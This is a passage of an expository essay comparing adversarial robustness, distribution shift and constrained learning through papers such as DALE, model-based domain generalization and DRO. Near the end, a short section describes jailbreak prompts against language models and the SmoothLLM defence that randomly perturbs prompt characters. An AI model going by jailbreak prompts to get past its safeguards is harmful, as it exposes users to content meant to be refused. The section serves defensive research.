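# Are robustness, constraint satisfaction and out-of-distribution generalization one problem or three?

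## The three properties and what it would mean for them to be one

Machine learning fits a model to examples, and researchers usually judge the model by its average error on new examples from the same source. A model with a low average error can still be unfit for use, and three lines of research each address one way this happens. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep giving the right output when an opponent alters the input. An image classifier lacks it if someone can change its label for a photograph by adjusting the pixels too slightly for a viewer to notice. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization is good performance on data from a different distribution than the training data, such as tissue images from a hospital that supplied none of the training images. Constraint satisfaction means keeping a specified quantity within a limit while pursuing an objective, as when a delivery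 robot must hurry without running into people.

The three problems look mathematically similar, and some researchers work on all of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a doctoral thesis, covers input perturbations and distribution shifts in separate parts, and opens the part on perturbations with a chapter based on constrained learning. If the three are one problem, a method that solves any of them should help with the others, and alignment research (the effort to make AI systems behave as their designers intend) need not split them among separate teams. If they are only similar, a classifier's robustness is not evidence that an agent will respect its constraints.

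### Three definitions

Take a classifier $f$, an input $x$ with correct label $y$, and a loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ that measures how wrong the output is. The designer fixes a perturbation set $\Delta$, the stated collection of changes $\delta$ that an opponent may make to the input. Usually this is every change smaller than some size $\epsilon$, though any set will do. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, write the goal as

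$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the loss on an example under the most damaging permitted change. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ averages these worst losses over all examples, and the outer minimum selects the classifier with the lowest average. Adversarial training approximates the inner maximum by repeatedly nudging the input in the direction that raises the loss, then updates the model on the altered input. This search is not guaranteed to find the worst change, so measured robust accuracy may be higher than the true value.

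The word "worst" matters because a model can withstand random noise and still fail on a much smaller change chosen to fool it. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a survey by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), cites a result for classifiers whose decision boundaries curve only gently. The random noise needed to fool such a classifier is larger than the smallest adversarial change by a factor on the order of $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of values in the input. For an image of 150,000 values, that factor is in the hundreds.

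For OOD generalization the unit is the domain, one setting that data come from. Write $(X^e,Y^e)$ for inputs and labels in domain $e$, and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ for the set of all domains the model might meet. Training data come from only a finite part of that set. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, state the problem as

$$\min_{f}\ \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(X^e),\,Y^e\big)\big].$$

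Here we average the model's loss within each domain, seen or unseen, and judge the model by the worst of these averages. Domains can differ in two ways. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs $\mathbb{P}(X^e)$ changes. For example, hospitals stain and light their tissue samples differently, but whether a cell is cancerous does not depend on the stain. In concept shift, the relation of labels to inputs $\mathbb{P}(Y^e\mid X^e)$ changes. The standard toy example is ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colours are correlated with their labels in a way that can vary by domain. Shape is a core feature because it determines the label, and colour is a spurious one.

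The problem has no solution without some assumption about $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$. Suppose $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains a domain identical to a training domain except that every label is reversed. Any classifier that does well in one must do badly in the other.

Constraint satisfaction needs two quantities where the other properties need one. Its standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An agent moves among states by choosing actions, and each action brings a reward and also a cost. The agent's policy $\pi$ is its rule for choosing actions. With $V_r^\pi$ for the expected total reward and $V_c^\pi$ for the expected total cost, both usually discounted so that later steps count for less, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the most common version as

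$$\max_{\pi}\ V_r^{\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^{\pi}\le\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is the limit. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates such a limit with an electric car that must use less energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger. The example also shows the weakness of an average. A policy that strands the car on one trip in ten can satisfy the formula if the other nine trips use little power. The stricter version requires the limit to hold in every case, which means with probability one:

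$$\Pr\Big[\textstyle\sum_h \gamma^h c_h\le\xi\Big]=1,$$

where $c_h$ is the cost at step $h$ and $\gamma$ the discount. Wachi and colleagues observe that this version usually buys more safety at the price of reward.

The same split exists outside reinforcement learning. In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can meet a requirement on average while systematically failing it in some region of its inputs, perhaps one corresponding to a particular group of users. The problem is worse with several requirements, because each can hold on average even though no region satisfies all of them.

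### Who picks the hard case

In the robustness formula, an opponent who can see the finished model chooses a new perturbation for every input. The designer knows in advance which perturbations are allowed, having defined the set $\Delta$. In the OOD formula, one domain is chosen for the whole stream of data, usually by circumstance rather than by an opponent, as when a hospital buys a different scanner. The designer has samples from some domains and often no description of the rest. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues draw much the same contrast when they call OOD generalization the more abstract notion, because nobody has a mathematical description of the set of plausible changes for most natural corruptions of an image.

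The difference also affects training. Adversarial training generates new hard cases against the current model at every step, whereas *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (2022) notes that the training domains in domain generalization are usually fixed.

In a CMDP with an average limit, the states that come up depend on chance and the agent's own actions, so no one picks the test cases and the agent partly determines them itself. The designer knows the cost and the limit but may not know how the environment responds to actions. Some algorithms aim to keep the limit once learning has converged, while others guarantee it during learning as well, which matters if the learner is a real robot.

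A small example shows how much these choices matter. There are four equally likely inputs, and each can appear in the form it would take in domain A or in domain B. A model gets the first two wrong in A and the third wrong in B.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs from domain A | wrong | wrong | right | right | 50% |
| All inputs from domain B | right | right | wrong | right | 25% |
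| Opponent picks the domain for each input | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | 75% |

The model's error is 37.5% averaged over the two domains, 50% in the worst domain, and 75% against an opponent who chooses the domain separately for each input. If the requirement is an error of at most 40%, the model meets it on average but not in the other two cases. The error can never fall from one measure to the next in this order, because the worst domain's error is at least the average, and the opponent can always match the worst domain's error by choosing that domain for every input.

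The three counts can rank models in opposite orders, so they are not one scale with stricter and looser settings. A second model that errs on the first two inputs in both domains has an error of 50% on every count. The original model has a lower error on average, the same error in the worst domain, and a higher error against the opponent, so choosing between the two by average error selects the one that is easier to attack.

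The gap between 50% and 75% comes entirely from which distributions count as domains. If we add a domain in which the third input appears as in B and the others as in A, the worst-domain error also becomes 75%. More generally, *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) sets out conditions under which the error an opponent can cause by moving each input by at most $\epsilon$ equals the error under the worst distribution in a ball in the Wasserstein-∞ metric. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) informally explains this ball as every distribution that one can produce by moving each point by at most $\epsilon$. The distributions from real hospitals do not form such a ball.

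### Four senses of "one problem"

Someone who calls the three properties one problem may mean that the same notation covers them or that they are equivalent under stated assumptions. They may also mean that there is a reduction, where a solver for one can be used to solve another with bounded overhead, or that there is transfer in practice, where a method intended to improve one is observed to improve another. Practitioners mostly care about transfer. It can occur where no theorem predicts it, and none of the other three senses guarantees it.

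Writing the three properties in shared notation is easy and does not show that they are one problem. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) gives a single formula that can express average constraints, constraints that must hold in every case, and a cap on loss under adversarial inputs. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* treats each type of attack as a domain, so an unseen attack becomes an unseen domain. Both formulations let researchers apply methods from one problem to another. But the formula looks the same whether a symbol such as $\Delta$ or $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ stands for a set that the designer wrote down or one that nobody can describe.

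Training on the right objective also doesn't guarantee the right behaviour. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) trained large networks to minimize the loss of the worst-off group in the data. Without strong regularization, this failed because the networks could fit every training example, and once the average training loss is near zero, so is the training loss of the worst group. The networks failed only on new examples from some groups. Stronger regularization (pressure towards simpler models, or stopping training early) raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

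Equivalence is a stronger claim. Wachi and colleagues say that one constrained problem transforms into another if every limit in the original has a counterpart that permits exactly the same policies. Often the relation holds in only one direction. For example, capping a robot's expected number of unsafe steps at 0.1 also caps its probability of a violation at 0.1, but the reverse is not true. A robot that enters an unsafe zone in 5% of its runs and stays there for ten steps each time has a violation probability of 0.05, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a similar implication for a suitably chosen cost and concludes that the two formulations "are not equivalent".

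Whether two problems are equivalent can also depend on the definitions. Chamon and Ribeiro proved that, for bounded losses, a class of models is learnable under constraints if and only if it is learnable without them, from a similar number of samples. Boero and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the learner's objective value to be close to the true constrained optimum from both sides, because a learner that sees only samples can beat that optimum by ignoring constraints at points it never saw. In their counterexample, the learner must bring $\theta$ as close to 1 as possible while keeping $\theta\le x$ for practically every $x$ that can occur between 0 and 1. The true answer is $\theta=0$, but a learner with $N$ samples settles on the smallest $x$ in its sample. If values near zero are common enough, the error shrinks like $1/N$. If they are extremely rare, it can shrink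 like $1/\log N$, and halving the error then requires roughly squaring the number of samples.

The two results do not conflict, but "as learnable as" means less than it seems to. Chamon and Ribeiro themselves warn that for neural networks, even finding a model that satisfies the constraints can be hard. An equivalence also holds only under its assumptions. The proofs that restate domain generalization as a constrained problem, for instance, assume no concept shift.

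*On Reductions and Representations of Learning Problems in Euclidean Spaces* (Chornomaz, Moran and Waknine, 2024) defines a reduction from problem A to problem B as a pair of maps. One turns examples of A into examples of B, and the other turns solutions of B back into solutions of A. Any solution within $\alpha$ of the best for B must map to a solution within $\beta$ of the best for A. Reducing classification to a convex problem (one whose loss surface is bowl-shaped) in some cases requires a number of parameters exponentially larger than the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich a class of classifiers is.

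The guarantee also depends on how well anyone can solve the converted problem. *Learning Reductions that Really Work* (Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues, 2015) discusses the common method of sorting items into $k$ classes by training $k$ yes-or-no classifiers, one per class. If those classifiers err at an average rate $\epsilon$, the combined classifier errs at a rate of at most $(k-1)\epsilon$. With ten classes and a 12% average error, the bound is 108%, which rules out nothing. The conversion itself can also make the problem hard. If three classes lie at the values 1, 2 and 3 of a single feature, no linear rule can separate class 2 from the other two, although a linear rule can separate any two of the classes.

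Even if a reduction took little compute and had an excellent solver, it would not settle whether gains in one property transfer to another. The reduction applies only to a model trained on the converted problem. An engineer who has made an image classifier robust to small pixel changes has solved a different instance, with a perturbation set chosen for pixels, so the reduction implies nothing about how that classifier will perform at a new hospital.

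## Proofs that restate robustness and domain generalization as constrained problems

Two 2021 papers with overlapping authors each restated a worst-case learning problem as a constrained one. One covers adversarial robustness, and the other covers domain generalization, which is OOD generalization when the training data come from several known domains. If both problems have a constrained form, a single good method for constrained learning might solve both. This is the most direct mathematical argument for calling them one problem, and its strength depends on what each step of the proofs assumes.

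### Replacing a maximum with a bound

In *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, Robey and colleagues start from the min-max formula for robustness. They introduce a function $t(x,y)$ that assigns a number to every labelled example, and they write the problem as

$$\min_{f,\,t}\ \mathbb{E}\big[t(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\le t(x,y)\ \text{ for almost every } x,\,y \text{ and } \delta\in\Delta.$$

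Suppose an opponent can change an image in only three ways, which give losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Then $t$ must be at least as large as all three, and minimizing $t$ gives 0.9, the maximum. Real perturbation sets contain a continuous range of changes, each with its own constraint, so there are infinitely many constraints.

This step works for any maximum, because a number is at least as large as the maximum of a set exactly when it is at least as large as every member. It also rewrites the worst-domain formula as minimizing $t$ while keeping the average loss in every domain at or below $t$. So the step shows that the problems share a notation, which is the weakest of the four senses of "one problem".

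The constraints also differ from those a safe agent must respect. In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer fixes the limit, and a policy can break it. Here the bound $t$ is a variable, so even the most fragile classifier satisfies every constraint once $t$ is large enough, and its fragility appears as a bad objective value. Raising the collision limit for a delivery robot that hits people, by contrast, does not make the robot compliant.

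### From perturbations to distributions of perturbations

The second step does more. It uses Lagrangian duality, which attaches a price (a multiplier) to each constraint and adds the price times the violation to the objective. Write $\bar\lambda(x,\delta,y)\ge 0$ for the prices and $p(x,y)$ for the density of the data. For a fixed classifier, the priced objective is

$$\int t(x,y)\Big[p(x,y)-\int_\Delta\bar\lambda(x,\delta,y)\,d\delta\Big]dx\,dy\;+\;\int\bar\lambda(x,\delta,y)\,\ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\,dx\,d\delta\,dy.$$

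Only the first term contains $t$, and $t$ can take any value. If the bracket is positive somewhere, a hugely negative $t$ sends the total to minus infinity, and if it is negative, a hugely positive $t$ does the same. The only useful prices are therefore those that make the bracket zero, so that for each example the prices of all perturbations add up to that example's density. After division by the density they add up to one. The prices have become a probability distribution $\lambda(\delta\mid x,y)$ over perturbations, and the robustness problem becomes

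$$\min_f\ \max_\lambda\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\lambda(\delta\mid x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

This is Proposition 3.1 of the paper. The opponent no longer looks for one perturbation but chooses a distribution to draw perturbations from. The duality applies to $t$ with the classifier held fixed, and the problem is linear in $t$, so the argument works however complicated the network is. (Duality can fail in other settings, which a later section covers.)

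The new search is easier in one respect. For a neural network, the loss as a function of the perturbation has many local peaks, and a search can get stuck on a low one. The average loss under a distribution is linear in the distribution, so it has no such false peaks. Proposition 3.2 even gives a formula for the solution when the squared density has a finite integral:

$$\lambda^\star(\delta\mid x,y)=\left[\frac{\ell\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)-\mu(x,y)}{\gamma(x,y)}\right]_+ ,$$

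where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. Perturbations whose loss is below the cutoff $\mu$ get no probability, and the rest get probability in proportion to how far they exceed it. The constant $\gamma$ makes the total equal one.

In a toy case where perturbations are numbers from 0 to 1 and the loss equals the perturbation, the true worst loss is 1. A uniformly random perturbation gives an average loss of 0.5. The formula gives 0.667 with the cutoff $\mu=0$. Raising the cutoff to 0.9 gives 0.967 and shrinks $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.005, and a cutoff of 0.99 gives 0.997. The average approaches 1 but never reaches it, because a density cannot put all its weight on a single point.

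The example shows a weakness in the proof, which assumes that a best distribution exists. For a loss with a single sharp peak, there is none, because a more concentrated distribution always does better. The formula exactly solves the problem with a cap on how concentrated the distribution can be, and it recovers the worst perturbation only in the limit as $\gamma$ goes to zero. The optimal values are still equal if we read the maximum as a supremum, which distributions can approach without reaching.

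Computation also gets hard in the limit. Nobody knows the right $\gamma$ in advance, and when it is tiny, the distribution covers almost none of the perturbation set. The paper's algorithm, DALE, makes the crude choice $\mu=0$ and draws perturbations roughly in proportion to their loss, by taking uphill steps with random noise added. Without the noise, these steps become projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack in adversarial training. If the designer instead fixes $\lambda$ beforehand, say as Gaussian noise, the formula describes ordinary data augmentation. Proposition 3.1 thus gives a common description of several known methods, which differ in the non-optimal distribution they use. Both sides of the equivalence are versions of adversarial robustness, and neither includes a second domain or a safety limit.

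### A limit on ordinary error

The paper also contains a constraint of the more familiar kind, with a limit that the designer sets. Adversarial training usually makes a classifier worse on unaltered inputs. Robey and colleagues therefore minimize the worst-case loss subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]\le\rho,$$

which caps the average loss on unaltered data at $\rho$. The common alternative is to add the ordinary loss to the objective with a fixed weight, but the right weight varies from task to task. DALE adjusts the weight as it trains. The weight rises while the ordinary loss is above $\rho$ and falls, though never below zero, once the loss is under it. In one training run the network broke the limit at first, the weight climbed until the network met it, and then the weight dropped and training concentrated on robustness.

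The table gives results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attack takes 20 gradient steps and may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. TRADES is an established method that uses a fixed weight.

| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.0% | 0.01% |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.8% | 48.1% |
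| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| DALE, $\rho=0.5$ | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| DALE, $\rho=0.8$ | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, $\rho=1.0$ | 82.1% | 51.7% |

A looser limit raises robustness and lowers ordinary accuracy. When Robey and colleagues fixed the weight at each of ten values between 0.1 and 1.0, accuracy under attack never exceeded 49.5%, so adjusting the weight seems to help, but only by a point or two.

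This part of the paper comes close to a reduction, because a general solver for constrained learning handles a robustness problem with a guarantee. The guarantee requires a convex loss, a rich enough class of networks, at least one network that satisfies the limit by some margin, and enough data to estimate both averages reliably. Under these conditions, the optimal value computed from samples is close to the true one, and at least one network that minimizes the penalized objective has an ordinary loss that exceeds $\rho$ by no more than the sampling error. The proposition does not guarantee that training will find that network. The constraint also serves a different purpose from keeping an agent out of dangerous states, since it protects ordinary accuracy against the side effects of robustness.

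### Domain generalization as an invariance constraint

*Model-Based Domain Generalization*, by Robey and colleagues, starts from the worst-domain formula and makes two assumptions. The first is that a transformation $G$ carries data between domains. There is an underlying input $X$, such as a piece of tissue, and what hospital $e$ records is $X^e=G(X,e)$, the tissue under that hospital's stain and lighting. The second is that there is no concept shift, so a label is equally probable given the underlying input and given its version in any domain. Under these assumptions the problem becomes

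$$\min_f\ \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f(G(X,e)),\,Y\big)\Big].$$

Domain generalization now looks much like adversarial robustness. If we replace $x+\delta$ in the robustness formula with $G(x,e)$ (the paper on perturbations allows such general transformations), the two problems differ only in the order of the maximum and the average. The order matters, because it made the difference between errors of 50% and 75% in the earlier example with four inputs.

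The next step removes it. Call a classifier $G$-invariant if $f(x)=f(G(x,e))$ for every domain $e$ and practically every $x$, which means that changing the hospital never changes the prediction. An invariant classifier has the same loss in all domains, so the maximum has nothing left to choose, and the problem becomes

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x)=f(G(x,e))\ \text{ for every } e \text{ and almost every } x.$$

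For these classifiers, the order of the maximum and the average also no longer matters. An opponent who picks a different hospital for each image does no more damage than one who picks a single hospital for all of them. Robustness to $G$, performance in the worst domain and ordinary accuracy are then the same quantity, so robustness and out-of-distribution generalization are equivalent for these classifiers.

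However, the equivalence covers only covariate shift, and it compares the two problems only after restricting both to invariant classifiers. The classifier with the lowest worst-domain error in a given model class may not be invariant. Suppose the class contains two classifiers. One ignores the stain and errs on 30% of images everywhere, while the other reacts to the stain and errs on 10% at one hospital and 20% at another. The second has the lower worst-domain error, but it violates the invariance constraint, so the solution to the constrained problem is the first. This cannot happen if the class is rich enough to contain the best possible predictor, because under the two assumptions $G$ does not change the label probabilities, so the best predictor can ignore it too. Real networks fall somewhere between the two-classifier example and a class that rich.

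Exact invariance is too strict to enforce, so Robey and colleagues only require the average disagreement between predictions on $X$ and on $G(X,e)$ to stay below a margin $\gamma$ (a different quantity from the $\gamma$ of Proposition 3.2). They then price these constraints and work from samples. Their main theorem bounds the difference between the original optimal value and the one computed this way:

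$$\big|P^\star-D^\star\big|\ \le\ L\gamma+\varepsilon k\big(1+\lVert\lambda^\star_{\text{pert}}\rVert\big)+O\big(\sqrt{\log N/N}\big).$$

The first term accounts for the margin. The second accounts for using networks that match an ideal class of functions only to within $\varepsilon$, and it grows with the size of the multipliers $\lambda^\star_{\text{pert}}$. The third accounts for having only $N$ samples. $L$ and $k$ are constants.

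The bound has no term for the number of training domains or for how far the unseen ones lie from them. If all the training hospitals use the same stain, a network could satisfy every constraint that can be checked on the training data and still fail on another stain. The bound also compares optimal values rather than bounding the trained network's error at a new hospital. The theory assumes samples from the underlying distribution of $X$, but the paper acknowledges that nobody has them, so the algorithm uses images from the training domains instead.

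$G$ is also unknown, so Robey and colleagues learn an approximation with an image-translation network that separates each image into content and style and then recombines the content with a new style. During training, the algorithm restyles each image, measures how much the prediction changes, and raises the weight on that change while it exceeds the margin. On Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from several hospitals, the method reached 94.8% accuracy on an unseen hospital, against 73.3% for ordinary training. On FMoW, which contains satellite images, it reached 52.3%, against 51.3%. Robey and colleagues attribute the first gain to the learned network's ability to vary colour and brightness. The second gain was small, probably because aerial scenes from different places and years differ in ways that restyling does not reproduce.

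### Success where the assumptions fail

ColoredMNIST, the set of coloured digits, violates the second assumption, so the theorem does not apply to it. In the paper's version, colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in a third. Label noise limits a classifier that uses only shape to 75% accuracy. The method still averaged 68.5% across the three test domains, while none of the 14 baselines averaged more than 40.7%. In the hardest test, where models were trained on the 90% and 80% domains and tested on the 10% domain, the method scored 63.5%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary training.

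This result cannot confirm the theorem, but the constrained problem still has the right solution. In an equal mix of the 90% and 10% domains, colour agrees with the label half the time and carries no information about it. No classifier can therefore average more than 75% accuracy over the two domains, or exceed 75% in the worse one. A classifier that uses only shape reaches 75% in both, so it achieves the best possible worst-domain accuracy while ignoring colour, as invariance requires.

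The agreement disappears with a different collection of domains. If only the 90% and 80% domains could occur, a classifier that used only colour would be right at least 80% of the time, while the invariance constraint would limit accuracy to 75%. The assumption fails in the same way in both cases, but the restated problem gives the right answer in the first and a wrong one in the second. So the equivalence needs its assumption, even though the method can succeed without it.

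In this experiment, the learned transformation turns a red 5 into a green 5 without changing its shape, so the constraint removes exactly the spurious feature, colour. If the network had learned to change shapes and keep colours, the same algorithm would have trained a classifier to ignore the digit. Enforcing the constraint also matters. Accuracy in the hardest test fell from 63.5% to 27.2% when Robey and colleagues froze the weight on the constraint, and to 22.5% when they used the restyled images only as extra training data. Techniques from constrained optimization clearly helped OOD generalization here, but the method was designed for that purpose, so this is not transfer between properties.

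### Distributionally robust optimization

Both worst-case formulas are special cases of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), a field with roots in statistics, operations research and control theory. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey it. The designer specifies an ambiguity set $\mathcal{Q}$, a family of distributions consistent with whatever is known, and looks for the decision that does best under the worst member:

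$$\min_f\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

For adversarial robustness, the matching set of distributions is the Wasserstein-∞ ball described earlier, with labels held fixed. The worst distribution in this ball causes the same expected loss as attacking each point separately. Khim and Loh (2018) proved this in *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* for any loss that is continuous or takes finitely many values. If an opponent moves every point to its most damaging position within $\epsilon$, the moved points form a distribution inside the ball, so the worst distribution is at least as damaging as the pointwise attack. Conversely, any distribution in the ball can be produced by moving each point by at most $\epsilon$, so it can do no more damage than the pointwise attack.

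The equality no longer holds if the set is changed slightly, to a Wasserstein ball of finite order, which limits some average of the distances moved instead of the largest one. If the average distance over 100 points is limited to 0.1, an opponent can move a single point by 10 and leave the others where they are. Khim and Loh showed that the worst loss over such a ball is an upper bound on the adversarial loss, so adversarial robustness is the less demanding requirement.

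For classification, *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* proves that the game between classifier and opponent has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side gains by changing only its own. At equilibrium, the opponent chooses one shifted distribution for each class, and the total variation distance between them, which measures how little they overlap, determines the lowest achievable adversarial error. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) states the result as a duality between minimizing adversarial error and maximizing over distributions in Wasserstein-∞ balls. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) interprets the maximizing distributions as optimal attacks.

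Suppose two equally common classes sit on a line, one at 0 and the other at 1. A threshold at 0.5 makes no errors if the opponent can move points by up to 0.3. If the limit is 0.5, the opponent can move both classes to 0.5, and no classifier does better than guessing.

At the equilibrium, the best robust classifier is also the best ordinary classifier for a particular shifted distribution. In this sense, adversarial robustness is a kind of OOD generalization. But that distribution need not resemble the data from a new hospital. The proof also assumes that the classifier can have any decision boundary, which is not true of a particular network architecture. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* notes that its equivalences are specific to this kind of perturbation.

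Domain generalization fits the DRO formula trivially if $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of all domains, but this doesn't help without a description of that set. "Model-Based Domain Generalization" identifies a usable case, in which every test domain is a mixture of the training domains. The loss on a mixture is an average of the losses on its parts, so no mixture has a higher loss than the worst training domain. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues minimized this worst-case loss over groups in their data, a method known as GroupDRO.

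*Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (2020) considers combinations $\sum_e\alpha_eP_e$ of the training distributions $P_e$, whose weights $\alpha_e$ sum to one and can be as low as $-\eta$. These are ordinary mixtures when $\eta=0$, but $\eta>0$ also allows combinations that extrapolate beyond the observed domains and exaggerate the differences between them. Krueger and colleagues' risk extrapolation method rests on the same idea. A common version, VREx, penalizes the variance of the loss across training domains.

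In ColoredMNIST, much depends on the choice of $\eta$. We can see this by training on the 90% and 80% domains and comparing a rule that uses only colour with an ideal rule that uses only shape.

| | Error, 90% domain | Error, 80% domain | Worst error, $\eta=0$ | Worst error, $\eta=1$ | Error, 10% domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour rule | 10% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 90% |
| Shape rule | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

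With $\eta=0$, the min-max formula selects the colour rule, which fails badly in the 10% domain. For any $\eta$ above 0.5, it selects the shape rule. Including the 10% domain itself in the set would require weights of 8 and −7, so $\eta$ would have to be at least 7. The columns differ only in the set, which reflects the designer's assumption about which changes to expect; the data, loss and min-max formula are the same throughout.

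In the experiments on model-based domain generalization, GroupDRO scored 10.2% in the 10% domain, about as this calculation predicts. The calculation does not predict VREx's score of 10.1%. Part of the reason may be that hyperparameters were chosen by holding out one training domain at a time. The colour rule beats the shape rule on both training domains, so this procedure favours models that rely on colour. Even with a suitable set in the theory, training may not find the matching classifier.

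Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for an internal representation $\Phi$ of the input whose relation to the label, $\mathbb{P}(Y^e\mid\Phi(X^e))$, is the same in every domain. Shape meets this condition, but colour does not, because colour agrees with the label in 90% of one training domain and 80% of the other. The condition is also a constraint, and it directly targets concept shift, which the proof for $G$-invariance excludes. The method needs no transformation $G$, but it relies only on differences between the training domains. In the same experiments, it averaged 40.3% on ColoredMNIST. On Camelyon17 it scored 60.9%, which was below ordinary training, and its results varied widely between runs.

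Maurya, Barik and Honorio (2022), in *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, make the opposite choice and treat OOD generalization as adversarial training inside a ball of radius $\epsilon$. They argue that without information about the shift, it makes sense to prepare for the worst. For linear regression their closed-form solution implies that the worst squared loss on an example is

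$$\big(|w^\top x-y|+\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_*\big)^2,$$

where $\lVert w\rVert_*$ measures the size of the weights. With weights $(3,4)$, Euclidean distance and $\epsilon=0.1$, the training allows for an extra error of 0.5. If a new instrument adds 1 to every reading of the first feature, the prediction moves by 3, six times as far. The ball still contains countless shifts that no instrument produces, and the model pays for protection against those. Preparing for the worst does not avoid an assumption about the shift, because $\epsilon$ and the shape of the ball are that assumption.

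Constraint satisfaction fits this framework less well, because the DRO formula has a single loss and no separate cost function. One can add a limit, as DALE does for ordinary error, but the proofs still assume that the classifier does not influence which inputs it receives. They therefore do not apply without modification to agents, whose actions help determine the states they encounter.

### One thesis on all three kinds of input

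Robey's thesis is the broadest attempt to treat these subjects together. Its first two parts cover perturbations and distribution shifts, and its third covers jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce content it should refuse. The first two parts use many of the same methods. One chapter relaxes adversarial robustness by requiring a classifier to withstand all but a small fraction of perturbations. A later chapter relaxes domain generalization in the same way, by minimizing a high quantile of the loss across domains instead of the maximum. Another chapter presents a method that learns a generative model of a real-world shift, treats the model's outputs as a perturbation set, and applies tools that certify robustness. In that chapter, a robustness method solves an OOD problem to the extent that the generative model captures the shift.

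The part on jailbreaks has the same aim but uses less of the same mathematics. Its main defence, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and aggregates the model's responses. It works because attack strings found by automated search tend to fail when their characters are changed. On two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, using more than six copies with randomly swapped characters cut the success rate of one such attack to below 1%. The method needs no retraining, multipliers or transformation between domains. It resembles randomized smoothing, an older defence for image classifiers that averages predictions over noisy copies of the input, so it shares with the rest of the thesis a technique for perturbed inputs, not the constrained form of the 2021 proofs.

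## Whether a solver for one problem can be used to solve another

Researchers have gone beyond restating adversarial robustness and constraint satisfaction in other forms and have proved reductions, which use a solver for one problem to solve another. The main ones turn both problems into ordinary learning, where training and test data come from the same distribution, so they do not address the difference between training and test distributions that defines OOD generalization.

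Most of these results use the probably approximately correct (PAC) learning framework. A class of models is PAC learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples from any data distribution, returns with probability at least $1-\delta$ a model whose error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class. The number of examples may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the class, but not on the distribution.

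### Robust learning from an ordinary learner

*Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) proves that one can train a robust classifier using a learning algorithm that isn't designed to handle opponents. This requires only running the algorithm on datasets and collecting the classifiers it returns, not changing how it works. Write $\mathcal{U}(x)$ for the set of inputs that an opponent may substitute for $x$, and $|\mathcal{U}|$ for the largest number of substitutes that any input has.

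Running an ordinary learning algorithm on a dataset that includes every permitted variant of every training image can still produce a classifier that is not robust. If each image has 1,000 variants and the classifier gets one of them wrong for every image, its error on the enlarged dataset is only 0.1%, but an opponent who finds those variants can make it fail on every image.

Montasser and colleagues use boosting, a standard way to combine many mediocre classifiers into an accurate one. The reduction runs the ordinary learner on a small sample of the enlarged dataset and accepts any classifier with an error of at most one third. It raises the weight of the variants that this classifier got wrong and runs the learner again. After enough rounds, at least five ninths of the classifiers are right on each variant, so a majority vote is right on every variant. The proof uses $112\ln n$ rounds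 for $n$ variants in total. For 1,000 images with 1,000 variants each, that is 1,548 rounds, and doubling the number of variants adds only 77.

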